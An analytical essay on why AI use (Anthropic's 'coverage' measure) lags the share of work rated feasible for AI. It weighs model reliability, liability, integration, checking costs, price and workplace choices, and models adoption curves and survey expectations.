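People have little reason to give AI a task if they expect to redo the work. The 2023 ratings include no estimate of how often AI fails at a task.

In the January 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic estimated how often Claude succeeded at tasks by having it judge its own work in transcripts of conversations from November 2025. Claude generally succeeded, but its success rate was lower on tasks that would take a person longer.

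Anthropic then recalculated how much of each occupation Claude can perform, weighting each task seen in the data by its importance in the job and by Claude's success rate. The invented grants officer shows the effect. The officer's three covered tasks take up 30%, 20% and 10% of working time, or 60% in all. Suppose Claude succeeds at 60% of the grant applications, 90% of the spending summaries and 80% of the questions about funders' rules. With working time as the measure of importance, the success-weighted figure is

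30% × 0.6 + 20% × 0.9 + 10% × 0.8 = 44%.

Some occupations keep a high score after this adjustment. Anthropic found that Claude was proficient at much of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. Yet only 26.7% of data entry keyers in Bick and colleagues' survey use generative AI for their job. Unreliable output probably doesn't explain why the other 73% don't use it, unless their documents are much harder than the ones people give Claude.

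Success-weighted coverage is a better measure of what Claude accomplishes, but it cannot explain why people don't use Claude for other feasible tasks. Anthropic can observe success only on tasks that people bring to Claude, and people probably bring the ones they expect to go well. Success on the other tasks could be much lower. Transcripts also end before a client rejects a report or code fails in use, so Claude may have counted some failures as successes.

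The November data predate Claude Opus 4.5 and every later model. Models can now complete much longer tasks, so the old success rates understate what they can do. But the average success rate may not have risen as much. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that Anthropic's employees start on harder problems as soon as a new model is available. If other users do the same, the average could stay flat while Claude becomes useful for far more work. Measuring success at a fixed task length would be a fairer test of progress.

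Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains, Learning Benefits* (2026) reports a mid-2026 figure of 93% for Claude conversations that produced useful outcomes. This doesn't mean that Claude now succeeds 93% of the time, because a conversation can be useful even if Claude doesn't finish the task.

People also don't always delegate more as the product improves. Directive conversations, in which people hand Claude a whole task, rose from 27% of app use in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic suggests that new features such as file creation and persistent memory may have encouraged people to work alongside Claude. Such a change slightly lowers coverage, even if people get more done, because the study gives this kind of augmentative use half credit.

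### Legal and liability limits

The law usually reserves some decisions, such as prescribing a drug, for licensed professionals. It also holds a person or a company responsible for mistakes, and privacy rules limit where confidential information can go. These constraints would remain even if models improved, unless legislators, courts and professional bodies changed the rules or insurers accepted the risk.

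Licensing and liability restrict automated use much more than augmentative use. A lawyer who has AI draft a contract, then corrects and signs it, does not break any rule about who may practice law. The task would still meet the 2023 standard if the lawyer finished it in half the time.

In legal work, theoretical exposure is 89% and coverage is 20.4%. If liability forced lawyers to stay involved in every feasible task, all use would be augmentative, which the coverage formula counts at half weight, so coverage could still reach 44.5%. At least 24 points of the 68.6-point gap must therefore have some other cause. Confidentiality rules that keep lawyers from using AI at all could be one, as could factors unrelated to law.

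Some law firms already let AI write first drafts. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. One is a law firm where junior and senior lawyers now review AI drafts together so that the juniors still develop judgment, according to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. The firm has moved much of the writing to AI but kept a lawyer responsible for the result.

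There is little direct evidence of how much legal rules limit AI use. Strict privacy rules could explain the low adoption rates of medical secretaries and bank tellers, but rigid office procedures could explain them equally well. It would be useful to compare workers who do the same task under different rules, for example in two states with different licensing laws.

### Missing software and data

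An LLM in a chat window can draft a reply to a customer, but it cannot look up the order or issue the refund unless someone has connected it to the company's systems. The company has to build or buy that connection, decide what data the LLM may read and change, and fix the connection when it breaks.

Companies have found building AI into their existing processes harder than giving employees a chatbot. Axios' *Companies struggle to scale AI tools* (2026) describes a survey by Anna Jacobson in which about 90% of respondents had adopted general-purpose chatbots, but this integration was going more slowly. Jacobson called the path from potential to results "long and difficult".

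Even so, missing software seems to explain only a little of why some feasible tasks have coverage and others have none. In Mouchel and colleagues' test sample, 14% of feasible tasks had any coverage. About a quarter of all feasible tasks were rated 1 in 2023, meaning they needed no added software. A covered task had a higher rating than an uncovered one 54% of the time, counting ties as half. Since there are only two possible ratings, the share of tasks rated 1 was roughly 8 percentage points higher among covered tasks than among uncovered ones.

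These numbers imply that about 18% of the feasible tasks that need no added software have coverage, compared with about 13% of those that need it. If the second group caught up, coverage would rise from 14% to 18% of feasible tasks, leaving 82% with none.

The estimate counts every task equally and relies on ratings that contain many errors. It also misses connections that the raters overlooked, as with drug refills, which are rated 1 but depend on access to records. The estimate covers only whether a task reaches the usage threshold, and software probably has more effect on how heavily people use AI, because tasks rated 1 get about seven times as much Claude use per task as those rated 0.5.

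Better models make the missing software easier to build. 虎嗅网 describes two cases from the company interviews in which people built their own. A former airport operations manager made a program to track vehicles, and quality inspectors at a chemical plant made one to monitor filtration rates. The inspectors had no programming experience and learned from Claude that they were using Python.

Someone still has to maintain such programs. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard this way but gave up after working out what it would cost. AI may take over more of the maintenance, but a company must still decide who is responsible when a homemade tool gives wrong answers.

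Some workplaces do too little of their work on computers for AI to help much. An LLM cannot speed up much of the paperwork in a workshop that keeps its records on paper, for example. Henseke found that AI adoption follows exposure more closely in European countries where more workers regularly use computers.

### The cost of checking

Checking takes time even when the AI has made no mistakes, because the person doesn't know that in advance. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and that instructing the AI and checking its work take 20 minutes. If the output is unusable, the worker does the whole task by hand. With a success rate s, the expected time is

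20 + (1 − s) × 60 minutes.

| Success rate (%) | Expected time with AI (minutes) | Time saved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 17 |
| 70 | 38 | 37 |
| 90 | 26 | 57 |
| 100 | 20 | 67 |

In this invented case, the AI has to succeed about 83% of the time to meet the 2023 standard of halving the time taken. Each further percentage point of success saves another 36 seconds, but even a perfect model saves only 40 minutes if the worker still checks everything. To save more, the worker has to check less, which depends on trust, how serious an error would be and who would be blamed for it.

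Anthropic's own workforce is an example of people who have hardly any other obstacle to using AI. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's use of AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves. They combined employment records, usage logs, output measures, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and hiring scorecards with 17 interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

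Agents' total working hours passed those of employees in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively worked six hours for every hour employees worked, not counting agents that run entirely on their own. Engineers' code contributions had risen fivefold in six months. Sales staff closed more deals per person, and the company processed more contracts.

Wilmers and colleagues concluded that human attention had become the limit on what agents could produce. Non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond, and one employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

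Because the agent spends 80% of a session waiting for its user, faster models would save little time. In a 100-minute session, a model that works twice as fast would save 10 minutes, while a user who answers twice as fast would save 40. A more capable model could save more time than a faster one by asking fewer questions, provided that users let it continue without their input.

The cost of this waiting is less clear. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle employee. Someone who directs six agents at once will keep most of them waiting but may still get more done than with one agent that never waits.

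The ratio of six to one also does not measure how much of Anthropic's work AI does, because six agents could spend the day searching for the same software bug. Wilmers and colleagues did not calculate coverage for Anthropic's staff, so these figures do not show how far the company has closed its own gap.

Employees have responded by spending more effort on what the study calls "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools to track what they do. Its share of employees' interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), which relays an article in the Guardian, gives the 22% as a share of employees' time, but the share of time could be much lower than the share of sessions. Meetings also grew by 20% for the median employee over a year. Some of that reflects the company's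 rapid growth, but meetings also took up 16% more time for technical staff who don't manage anyone.

The person who saves time by using AI is sometimes not the one who has to check its output. 虎嗅网 reports that interviewees in the 58-company study spoke of "Claude grenades", where a heavy user sends the IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions, or uses Claude to write an email to the whole company, and leaves everyone else to work out what the text means. At another company, the chief investment officer discovered that AI-generated financial forecasts relied on outdated assumptions. Recipients who often have to decipher or check AI work may well become less willing to accept it, however much time it saves the sender.

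Automated tests can catch many errors in code before a person looks at it, which probably helps explain why programmers have the highest coverage. Similar tests would reduce the checking that contracts and forecasts need, but they are much harder to write because people often disagree about what a correct answer is.

Anthropic is an unusual employer. In an earlier study, it acknowledged that its engineers hold a privileged position, with early access to the newest tools. It also sells AI, so it benefits from the idea that the people using AI are now the limiting factor. Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of the October study, which came out before the company's expected stock market listing. The waiting times come from usage logs, which are more convincing than opinions, but outsiders cannot see those logs.

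### Price

AI can be technically able to do a task and still cost more than a person would. The 2023 ratings don't reflect this difference because they measure time saved, not money.

Anthropic estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks, and that the tasks they can do make up 34% of all US working hours. But robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If both figures are shares of working time, robots are cost-competitive for less than 1% of the work they can do. According to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study, a robot with cameras and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result, and automating those other tasks would cost about five times as much as having a person do them.

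Robot prices have been falling by about 3% a year. Anthropic estimates that at that rate, the cost-competitive share would take 40 years to reach 10%. By then, prices would have fallen by about 70%. A 20% fall, which would take about seven years, would raise the share to only 0.8%.

LLM prices have fallen far faster than that. LLMs also run on computers that office workers already have, whereas a company has to buy robots and often rearrange the workplace around them. For most office tasks, the worker's time costs much more than the AI. If the worker in the checking example earns $30 an hour, the 20 minutes of instructing and checking cost $10. If the AI costs 50 cents, halving its price would save 25 cents, while halving the worker's time would save $5.

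Price is unlikely to explain much of the gap in ordinary office work, where most of the tasks not done with AI are short pieces of reading and writing. Henseke notes that generative AI is so cheap that workers can adopt it without their employer's help. Price can still matter when agents run for hours or when software sends millions of requests.

Better LLMs would do little for cooks or roofers, whose occupational groups are at the bottom of the March chart. Anthropic estimates that robots will remain too expensive for most of that work for decades. Robots also lack dexterity, and regulation and customers' preferences limit where companies can use them.

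### The choices of workers and managers

Workers with the same tools and tasks often differ in whether they use AI. Henseke cites research on 11 highly exposed occupations in Denmark that found women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used generative AI for work. The difference persisted between coworkers with the same mix of tasks. Model quality, the law and price are much the same for two such coworkers, so they can't explain why one uses AI and the other doesn't.

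Danish workers who had not adopted AI most often said they needed training. Employer restrictions were another leading barrier. Women were more likely to mention training and doubts about whether AI would be useful, while men more often cited employer restrictions. Stated reasons can be excuses, but employers can offer training and lift restrictions without waiting for better models.

In Henseke's data from 35 European countries, adoption rises more steeply with exposure among workers with a university education, among those whose jobs involve more abstract work, and where employees have a say in workplace decisions. The size of the workplace makes no difference. Bick and colleagues, by contrast, compared the US and Europe and found that employers' encouragement was the main reason for differences between countries. Both findings can be right, because a skilled worker can experiment alone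 with a free chatbot, as many probably did in early 2024 when Henseke's interviews took place, while wider use may depend on managers who provide tools and training.

*Working with AI* looks more closely at how companies make these decisions. Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 US companies in manufacturing, law, trucking, publishing, hedge funds and technology startups. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the interviews were anonymous and that the researchers chose companies for variety, not to represent the economy. All the companies were Anthropic customers, so the interviews can show what slows down a company that has already bought AI, but not why others never started using it.

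Anthropic groups the companies' experiences into three approaches. In top-down automation, managers choose a process for AI to take over, which requires them to know the work well enough to specify it. In bottom-up experimentation, employees find their own uses for AI, as the chemical plant's inspectors did, but what they learn may never reach other departments. Reorganizing around AI goes furthest, because the company changes people's roles to suit what AI can now do.

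Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved this kind of reorganization, which makes sense when a task is one step in a longer process. If a contract takes ten days because three people must approve it, AI that cuts the drafting from four hours to two makes almost no difference to the customer. The company gains much more if it also changes who approves what. Such changes are slow and can threaten people's positions, so a feasible task may not be done with AI because the surrounding jobs have stayed the same.

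Anthropic has made such changes itself. A product design team at the company used to write short texts for its website, including greetings. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the team began using AI for this work in spring 2026 and then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Among employees who had been at Anthropic at least a year, moves between departments were 50% more common in 2026 than in 2025. Anthropic had tripled in size within a year, so it could find new work for these employees more easily than most employers could.

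Workers also have reason to keep quiet about the time they save. According to 虎嗅网, of the AI uses in the interviews that had a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% benefited employees directly, and 1% gave them more rest. One executive found that employees were hiding the time they saved because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. At other companies, managers used AI-generated reports on workloads and error rates to question employees about drops in efficiency.

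AI use that employees hide still appears in Claude's traffic, so secrecy doesn't directly lower coverage, but it keeps coworkers from copying methods that work. Stronger models would save employees more time, but employees would probably be no more willing to report the savings unless employers shared the benefits.

### How much could better models close?

The most direct effect of better models is to make output more reliable. They can also reduce checking and make missing software cheaper to build, but they do not change licensing laws or employers' bans, or determine who benefits from the time saved. The available evidence only partly shows how much of the gap comes from causes that better models can address and how much comes from those they cannot.

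Computer work offers the best starting point. Covered tasks take up about 37.5% of working time, and adoption rates for some of the most AI-assisted computing tasks are around 55%. If that rate applied to all covered tasks, workers who don't regularly use AI for them would account for

0.45 × 37.5% ≈ 17%

of the group's working time. Other people already do these tasks with AI, so a general inability of the models cannot be the main reason. Training, employers' rules, access to data and personal preference are better candidates, though some of these workers may have harder versions of the task. If the true adoption rate were 30%, this part would grow to about 26% of working time.

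Another 56.5 points of computer work is feasible but uncovered. If tasks that need added software were covered at the same level as the rest, that gap would shrink by less than 3 points, according to an estimate from Mouchel and colleagues' data that assumes computer work resembles the average. The remaining 54 or so points have no measured cause. Some are tasks that the 2023 raters should never have called feasible, and others are tasks people do with ChatGPT or do too rarely to reach the usage threshold, so neither workers' choices nor model improvements explain them.

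Even with perfect data, the shares of unused tasks attributed to each obstacle might not add up to 100%, because a task can have several obstacles at once. Suppose unreliable output alone holds back 30 out of 100 unused tasks, legal limits alone hold back 20, and both hold back the other 50. Better models alone would free 30 tasks and legal reform alone would free 20, but the other 50 need both, so it would be wrong to credit them to either one.

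A direct test would start with a random sample of feasible tasks that have no coverage. Experienced workers in each occupation would have current models attempt the tasks, and would record how often the results were good enough and how long they took to check. The failure rate would give the share of the gap that better models could close. Researchers could then ask workers and their managers why they had not used AI for the tasks it did well.

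## What the gap says about the pace of adoption

The March 2026 study measured coverage once, so it shows how far Claude use had spread by late 2025 but not how fast it was spreading. For example, the 33% coverage in computer and mathematical occupations could reflect very slow growth from 30% a year earlier or fast growth from 10%.

The size of the gap is also a poor guide to progress, because theoretical exposure changes as models improve. Across the US economy, 56% of work is feasible for AI and the average task-level adoption rate is 20%, a gap of roughly 36 percentage points. If use rose to 28% a year later while better models raised the feasible share to 70%, the gap would widen to 42 points even though AI use had grown by two-fifths. The gap could also narrow with no change in use if researchers rated the same tasks more strictly.

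AI use as a share of feasible work is a better measure. In this example it rises from 36% to 40%, which is at least a change in the right direction.

### An illustrative S-curve

New technologies often spread along an S-curve. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again when only reluctant users and difficult cases remain. On the logistic curve, the simplest S-curve, the log-odds of adoption rise by the same amount every year.

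The odds compare the part that has adopted with the part that hasn't. Coverage of computer work is 35% of its theoretical exposure, so the odds are 35 to 65, or 0.54. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

ln(0.35 ÷ 0.65) = −0.62.

A share of 35% has log-odds of ln(0.35 ÷ 0.65) = −0.62, and a share of 90% has log-odds of ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 2.20. Going from 35% to 90% of the feasible share therefore means raising the log-odds by about 2.8. That would take about 2.8 years if the log-odds rose by 1.0 a year, or about 5.6 years if they rose by 0.5 a year. Neither rate comes from the March study.

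| Years after the 2025 samples | Share of theoretical exposure at 1.0 a year (%) | Share at 0.5 a year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 1 | 59 | 47 |
| 2 | 80 | 59 |
| 3 | 92 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 80 |
| 6 | 99 | 92 |

The same yearly increase in log-odds adds a different number of percentage points depending on the starting share. An increase of 0.5 adds 12 points to a share of 50%, but only about 4 points to a share of 90%.

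Augmentative use gets only half credit, which with the current mix of use limits coverage of computer work to about 83%, or 88% of theoretical exposure. Coverage would never reach 90% of theoretical exposure unless people also automated more. The calculation can instead use the working time in covered tasks, which is about 37.5% of the total and 40% of the feasible part. Going from 40% to 90% takes 2.6 years at the faster rate and twice as long, 5.2 years, at the slower one. The choice of measure hardly changes these estimates.

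Estimating the pace of adoption requires at least two measurements made in the same way, and the March figure is only one. Nobody measured use when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, three years before the last sample. Even if use was near zero then, the rate depends on the starting value assumed. If use started at 1% of feasible computer work, the log-odds rose by about 1.3 a year, compared with about 2.1 a year if it started at 0.1%.

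### Two years of worker surveys

The Real-Time Population Survey, the source of the task-level adoption rates, provides two such measurements. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming 2024) combined the survey's August and November 2024 waves and found that 26% of employed respondents used generative AI for work. By May 2026 the share was 45%. The log-odds rose from −1.05 to −0.20 in a little over a year and a half, or about 0.5 a year. At that pace, 90% of workers would use generative AI for work around the end of 2030.

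This matches the slower of the two illustrative rates, but it describes how many workers use AI at all. Workers count as users once they do a single task with AI, and they may take years to start using it for other tasks. In 2024, about a quarter of workers used generative AI, but only 9% used it every workday. Of those who used it for work, about a third spent an hour or more on it on the days they used it. Bick and colleagues estimated that between 1% and 5% of all US work hours involved direct use of generative AI that year.

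Task-level adoption is closer to what coverage tries to measure. The survey covered tasks in four waves from August 2025 to May 2026, so comparing the first wave with the last would also give a rate of adoption for tasks. Over only nine months, the rates for most single tasks would be too noisy to compare, but an average across all tasks would be more reliable.

The Census Bureau's survey of businesses found that generative AI use rose from 3.7% of firms in December 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, according to Bick and colleagues. In log-odds, that is a rise of 0.4 in two months, or 2.4 a year, nearly five times the rate for workers. Two months of growth from such a low level is weak evidence about the following years, and the figures are much too old to describe firms now.

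Growth alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the 5.4% of firms using AI in February 2024 and the 26% of workers using it later that year. Bick and colleagues suggest that surveys of firms miss AI that employees adopt on their own. They quote Aaron Levie, founder of the cloud storage company Box, who saw the same thing in the early 2010s, when employees frustrated with their company's software started using Box at work without involving the IT department. Firm surveys may be better at detecting the later stage, when a company pays for AI and connects it to its own systems. That stage matters more for coverage because API traffic counts as fully automated.

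### What changed in Claude's traffic

The Economic Index provides several series on how people use Claude, but most of them describe the composition of use and not its amount. Anthropic published these figures in the January 2026 edition:

| Measure | January 2025 (%) | August 2025 (%) | November 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks, share of app conversations | 21 | 23 | 24 |
| Ten most common tasks, share of API traffic | – | 28 | 32 |
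| Computer and mathematical tasks, share of API traffic | – | 44 | 46 |
| Education tasks, share of app conversations | 9 | – | 15 |
| Automated use, share of app conversations | 41 | 49 | 45 |

The ten most common tasks take up a growing share of the total in the first two rows, but AI use for other tasks may also have grown a great deal. Those other tasks fell from 79% to 76% of app conversations between January and November. If the total number of conversations doubled in that time, use for those tasks grew by 92%.

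Use also shows signs of broadening. Computer and mathematical tasks fell from a peak of 40% of app conversations in March 2025 to 34% that November. Much of what replaced them was help with coursework, which the March 2026 study excludes, so the shift added less to coverage than it might seem.

The automated share of app conversations rose eight percentage points from January to August, then fell four by November. Extending the trend from the first two observations would have been misleading, since it would have put the share above half in November. Anthropic still thinks the underlying trend is toward automation and that the August figure exaggerated its speed. With only three observations, that is no more than a reasonable guess.

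### No second measurement of coverage

Repeated measurements of coverage would show the pace of adoption directly, but Anthropic seems not to have published a new value since March. In the June 2026 edition of the Index, Anthropic compared Claude users' answers with the existing coverage scores but didn't recalculate the scores. In mid-November, Anthropic's online dashboard for the Index still listed June 26, 2026, as its last update.

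Researchers could calculate coverage from the newer data, but the June edition's switch to larger, continuous samples makes comparison harder. They could adjust for the difference in sample size by keeping the usage threshold at the same share of traffic instead of at 100 observations.

Seasonal work is harder to measure. Anthropic found that tax-related requests were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A tax task that normally makes up 0.001% of traffic would therefore pass the threshold of about 0.0025% in a sample from April 14 but fail it in a sample from May. The March study used weeks in August and November, so it probably missed some work that people do with Claude only at certain times of year. Continuous data will catch more of this work, but a short peak can still disappear in an annual average.

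The products have changed too. In early 2026 many users moved from chatting with Claude to giving it long tasks in Claude Code, a tool for programmers, and Cowork, a similar tool for other work. The same task looks more automated in these tools. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has one human prompt. If a task's use moved entirely from augmentative conversations to such sessions, its coverage score would double from 0.5 to 1. Stronger models explain only part of the increase in automation, because Anthropic found that Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code even when the same model did the work.

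A long session may also include several tasks that would once have been separate conversations. If the classifier assigns the whole session to one task, the others lose observations and may fall below the threshold. Because the changes don't all move coverage in the same direction, a single correction factor won't work.

A fair comparison would use the same formula, 2023 ratings, task classifier and products for the old and new samples. This would show how much use had spread within chat and the API. It would help to publish a second figure that adds the newer products, to show how much they contribute. Anthropic now releases its data in monthly totals, so it could track the change over time instead of comparing only two dates.

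### Room to grow or a sign of AI's limits?

Without that curve, people have read the same chart in opposite ways. Massenkoff and McCrory expect coverage to approach theoretical exposure as models improve, more people adopt them and companies build them more deeply into their work. Romero (2026) argues in *Anthropic's New AI Report Accidentally Reveals an Industry-Sized Weak Spot* that the gap may instead show how much worse AI performs in real work than on benchmarks and in laboratory tests.

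Romero calls the study careful and honest about its limitations, and thinks its forecast is reasonable. But he objects that Massenkoff and McCrory treat the outcome as almost certain without explaining how it will come about. He assumes they are relying on scaling, the practice of building ever larger models. He also thinks the theoretical figure is inflated.

He is right about the missing explanation, but McCrory has since given one that doesn't rely on scaling alone. 赵 reports in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* that McCrory said at a Harvard event in September 2026 that companies also need complementary investments before AI raises their productivity. A large company may keep its data behind internal barriers, and a capable model is of little use until someone reorganizes that data and gives the model the relevant context. McCrory described a J-curve, in which companies first pay for experiments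 and reorganization and only later see the benefits. People at companies that use Claude similarly told Anthropic that the most valuable uses often required reorganizing roles.

McCrory also said that the range of tasks models can complete by themselves doubles every four to seven months. In the worker survey, the odds of using AI at work have grown by a factor of only about 1.7 a year. If capability were the main limit on use, adoption should have surged too. The two numbers measure different things, so the contrast isn't proof, but it is more consistent with slow organizations holding back adoption than with weak models doing so. Romero could reply that the doubling was measured with the kind of tests he distrusts.

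The two readings predict different paths for coverage. The earlier S-curve assumed that AI use could eventually reach all feasible work. If Romero is right, and if only 60% of the work rated feasible is worth doing with AI, then the log-odds describe progress toward that 60%.

| Years after the 2025 samples | No limit, 0.5 a year (%) | Limit of 60%, 0.5 a year (%) | Limit of 60%, 1.0 a year (%) |
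|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 1 | 47 | 42 | 48 |
| 2 | 59 | 48 | 55 |
| 3 | 71 | 52 | 58 |

It would take at least two more measurements to tell slow growth without a limit from fast growth toward a limit. After a year, the two are almost identical (47% and 48%), so even a large rise in the next coverage figure would fit both. They separate by the second year and are 13 points apart by the third.

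The groups where coverage rises would provide evidence sooner. If there is room to grow, coverage should increase in law, business and finance, where the gap is widest, as companies work through their contracts, data and procedures. If AI is less useful than the ratings suggest, coverage in those groups should stay low even as models improve, and growth should come mostly from coding and other work where people already use AI heavily. A persistent gap in law could still reflect liability rules, so it would support Romero's reading only if lawyers who had tried current models found the models' output too poor to use.

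What happens to new users could be another test. Urwin (2026) writes in *AI Probably Won't Take Your Job — But Someone Using it Might* that Anthropic found experienced users significantly more successful than newcomers at automating tasks with Claude. If people get better with practice, today's newcomers will close part of the gap without any improvement in the models. Alternatively, people for whom Claude works badly may give up, so that only the successful ones become experienced.

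Following the same people over time can separate these explanations. Wilmers and colleagues did so at Anthropic and found that employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is evidence that selection is not the whole explanation, although those employees had unusually good access to tools and help, and the tools were also improving.

Massenkoff and McCrory have the stronger case for part of the gap. Some workers already use AI for tasks that make up perhaps 17 points of computer work, so others in the same jobs could start. The disagreement is about the 56.5 points of computer work that were rated feasible in 2023 but are uncovered. Those ratings are almost the only evidence that AI would help with this work, and Romero has good reason to doubt them.

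### Personal computers and older technologies

In 1984, three years after the IBM PC went on sale, 25% of US workers used a computer for their job. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, about the same share used generative AI for theirs. Bick and colleagues copied the wording of their AI questions from the US government's October 1984 survey of computer use at work. When use outside work is included, generative AI has spread faster than the PC or the internet did.

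Dating both technologies from a product launch makes the comparison look more exact than it is. The 1984 question was about any computer, so the 25% probably includes people who used terminals connected to large office computers their employers had bought long before 1981. If so, PCs spread more slowly than the figure suggests, and AI's lead is larger.

In the 1980s a company had to buy an expensive machine for each new PC user, so the purchase showed some commitment, whereas a worker today can try a chatbot for free in a minute. The low cost helps explain why the number of AI users grew so quickly, but it does much less to speed up the later work of changing procedures and connecting company data. AI could therefore match the PC's early adoption rate while changing less work.

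Secretaries and other administrative workers were among the fastest to adopt computers. In 2024, however, office and administrative workers used generative AI less than their theoretical exposure predicted, while managers used it more than theirs predicted. If AI were following the path of the PC, the gap in office work would be one of the first to close, but coverage there is 34.3%, against theoretical exposure of 90%. Much of that coverage may come from companies' software rather than from office workers using AI themselves.

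In January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude use per person could even out across US states within two to five years. That would be about ten times as fast as the spread of earlier technologies. Anthropic cited Kalanyi and colleagues (2025), who found that economically important technologies took around half a century to spread fully across the country.

The estimate uses an index that divides a state's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so that 1 is the average. Anthropic assumed that every three months the logarithm of the index is multiplied by a constant, β (unrelated to theoretical exposure). The simplest calculation gives a β of about 0.77. At that rate, a state with twice the average use would be 9% above the average after two years. With a β of 0.99, which Anthropic chose to represent twentieth-century technologies, it would still be 90% above.

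The convergence estimate compares August 2025 with November 2025, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot rule out much slower convergence. Random error in the August figures would also make convergence look too fast in the simplest calculation. A state whose use was underestimated in August would tend to show a rise in November, even if nobody there had changed their habits.

States could use Claude equally without using AI for all feasible work. The index is relative, so every state could reach 1 while coverage stayed at 33%, or even while total use fell. Convergence shows that Claude is no longer confined to places with many technology workers, but not how long AI use will take to spread to the remaining feasible tasks. Worldwide, Anthropic found no sign that countries with low use were catching up.

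McCrory appears to work with a longer horizon than the two to five years. At Harvard he estimated that current models and patterns of use could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, and Zhao describes the estimate as assuming that the gains spread through the economy over a decade. If the log-odds of use rose by 0.5 a year, AI use would grow from 35% to 99% of feasible work in ten years. Even a forecast from inside Anthropic is therefore compatible with the slower of the two illustrative curves.

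### What Anthropic's staff and US workers expect

People who work at an AI company expect much faster change than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could handle 80% or more of their present work by 2030.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박, 2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, describes the survey, which took place in August 2026. Morning Consult questioned 10,980 US adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the adult population. An internal poll collected unweighted answers from 1,334 Anthropic employees across every department. On average, employed US adults expected AI to be able to do tasks that take up 28% of their working time by 2030, compared with 75% among Anthropic's staff.

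Part of this difference must come from the jobs. The US sample includes cooks and drivers, while many of Anthropic's staff write code. A rough adjustment is to treat everyone at Anthropic as having a computer job and multiply the US answer of 28% by the ratio of theoretical exposure in computer work (94%) to that in the whole economy (56%). This gives 47%, still far below Anthropic's 75%. Comparing programmers at Anthropic with programmers elsewhere would be much better.

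These answers, like Claude users' expectations for the next 12 months, are about what AI will be able to do, so they are closer to a forecast of theoretical exposure than of coverage. The standard is higher, though, than halving the time a task takes.

According to 박, staff and US adults largely agree on what AI can do now but diverge over the future. 91% of staff expect AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. When Morning Consult asked another 7,613 US adults in September, the share had risen to 44%.

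US workers and Anthropic's staff also report different experiences with the AI tools they already use. Of the US adults who use AI at work, 26% told Sacher and colleagues that a task well suited to AI takes a quarter of the usual time or less with it, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. That saving is well beyond the halving that the 2023 raters looked for, but respondents were thinking of favorable tasks and nobody timed the work.

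These beliefs about time savings strongly affect economic forecasts. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* models the US economy in 2030 and lets users set separately how capable AI will be and how widely people will use it. When Sacher and colleagues ran each respondent's answers through the underlying model, the median US adult's answers implied economic growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. According to 박, differences in expected time savings contributed most to this gap.

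Even the lower figure, implied by the typical US adult's answers, is more than twice the Federal Reserve's most optimistic growth forecast, which 赵 gives as about 2.4%. Either the public expects an economic boom without saying so, or the model turns fairly modest beliefs about AI into very high growth. The second seems more likely, because few people work out what their separate answers about capability, use and time savings imply together.

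Anthropic's staff use the newest models every day, so they may know something that others don't. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that the company could be a leading indicator of how AI will change work elsewhere. But its staff also have a financial interest in AI's success and face unusually low obstacles to using it. Their answers are much more informative about what models will be able to do than about how soon a hospital or a bank will use them.

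Half of the US adults made predictions for 2027 instead of 2030, so some of the public's expectations can be checked within about a year. The staff made predictions only for 2030.

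## Whether coverage predicts changes in employment

Massenkoff and McCrory designed coverage as an early warning of job losses, so a closing gap matters for workers if jobs tend to disappear where coverage is high. They have found little sign of this in their tests so far.

### Official job projections

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects how employment in each occupation will change from 2024 to 2034. Massenkoff and McCrory compared these projections with coverage and found that projected growth over the decade is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 percentage points of additional coverage. Theoretical exposure (β) alone shows no such correlation.

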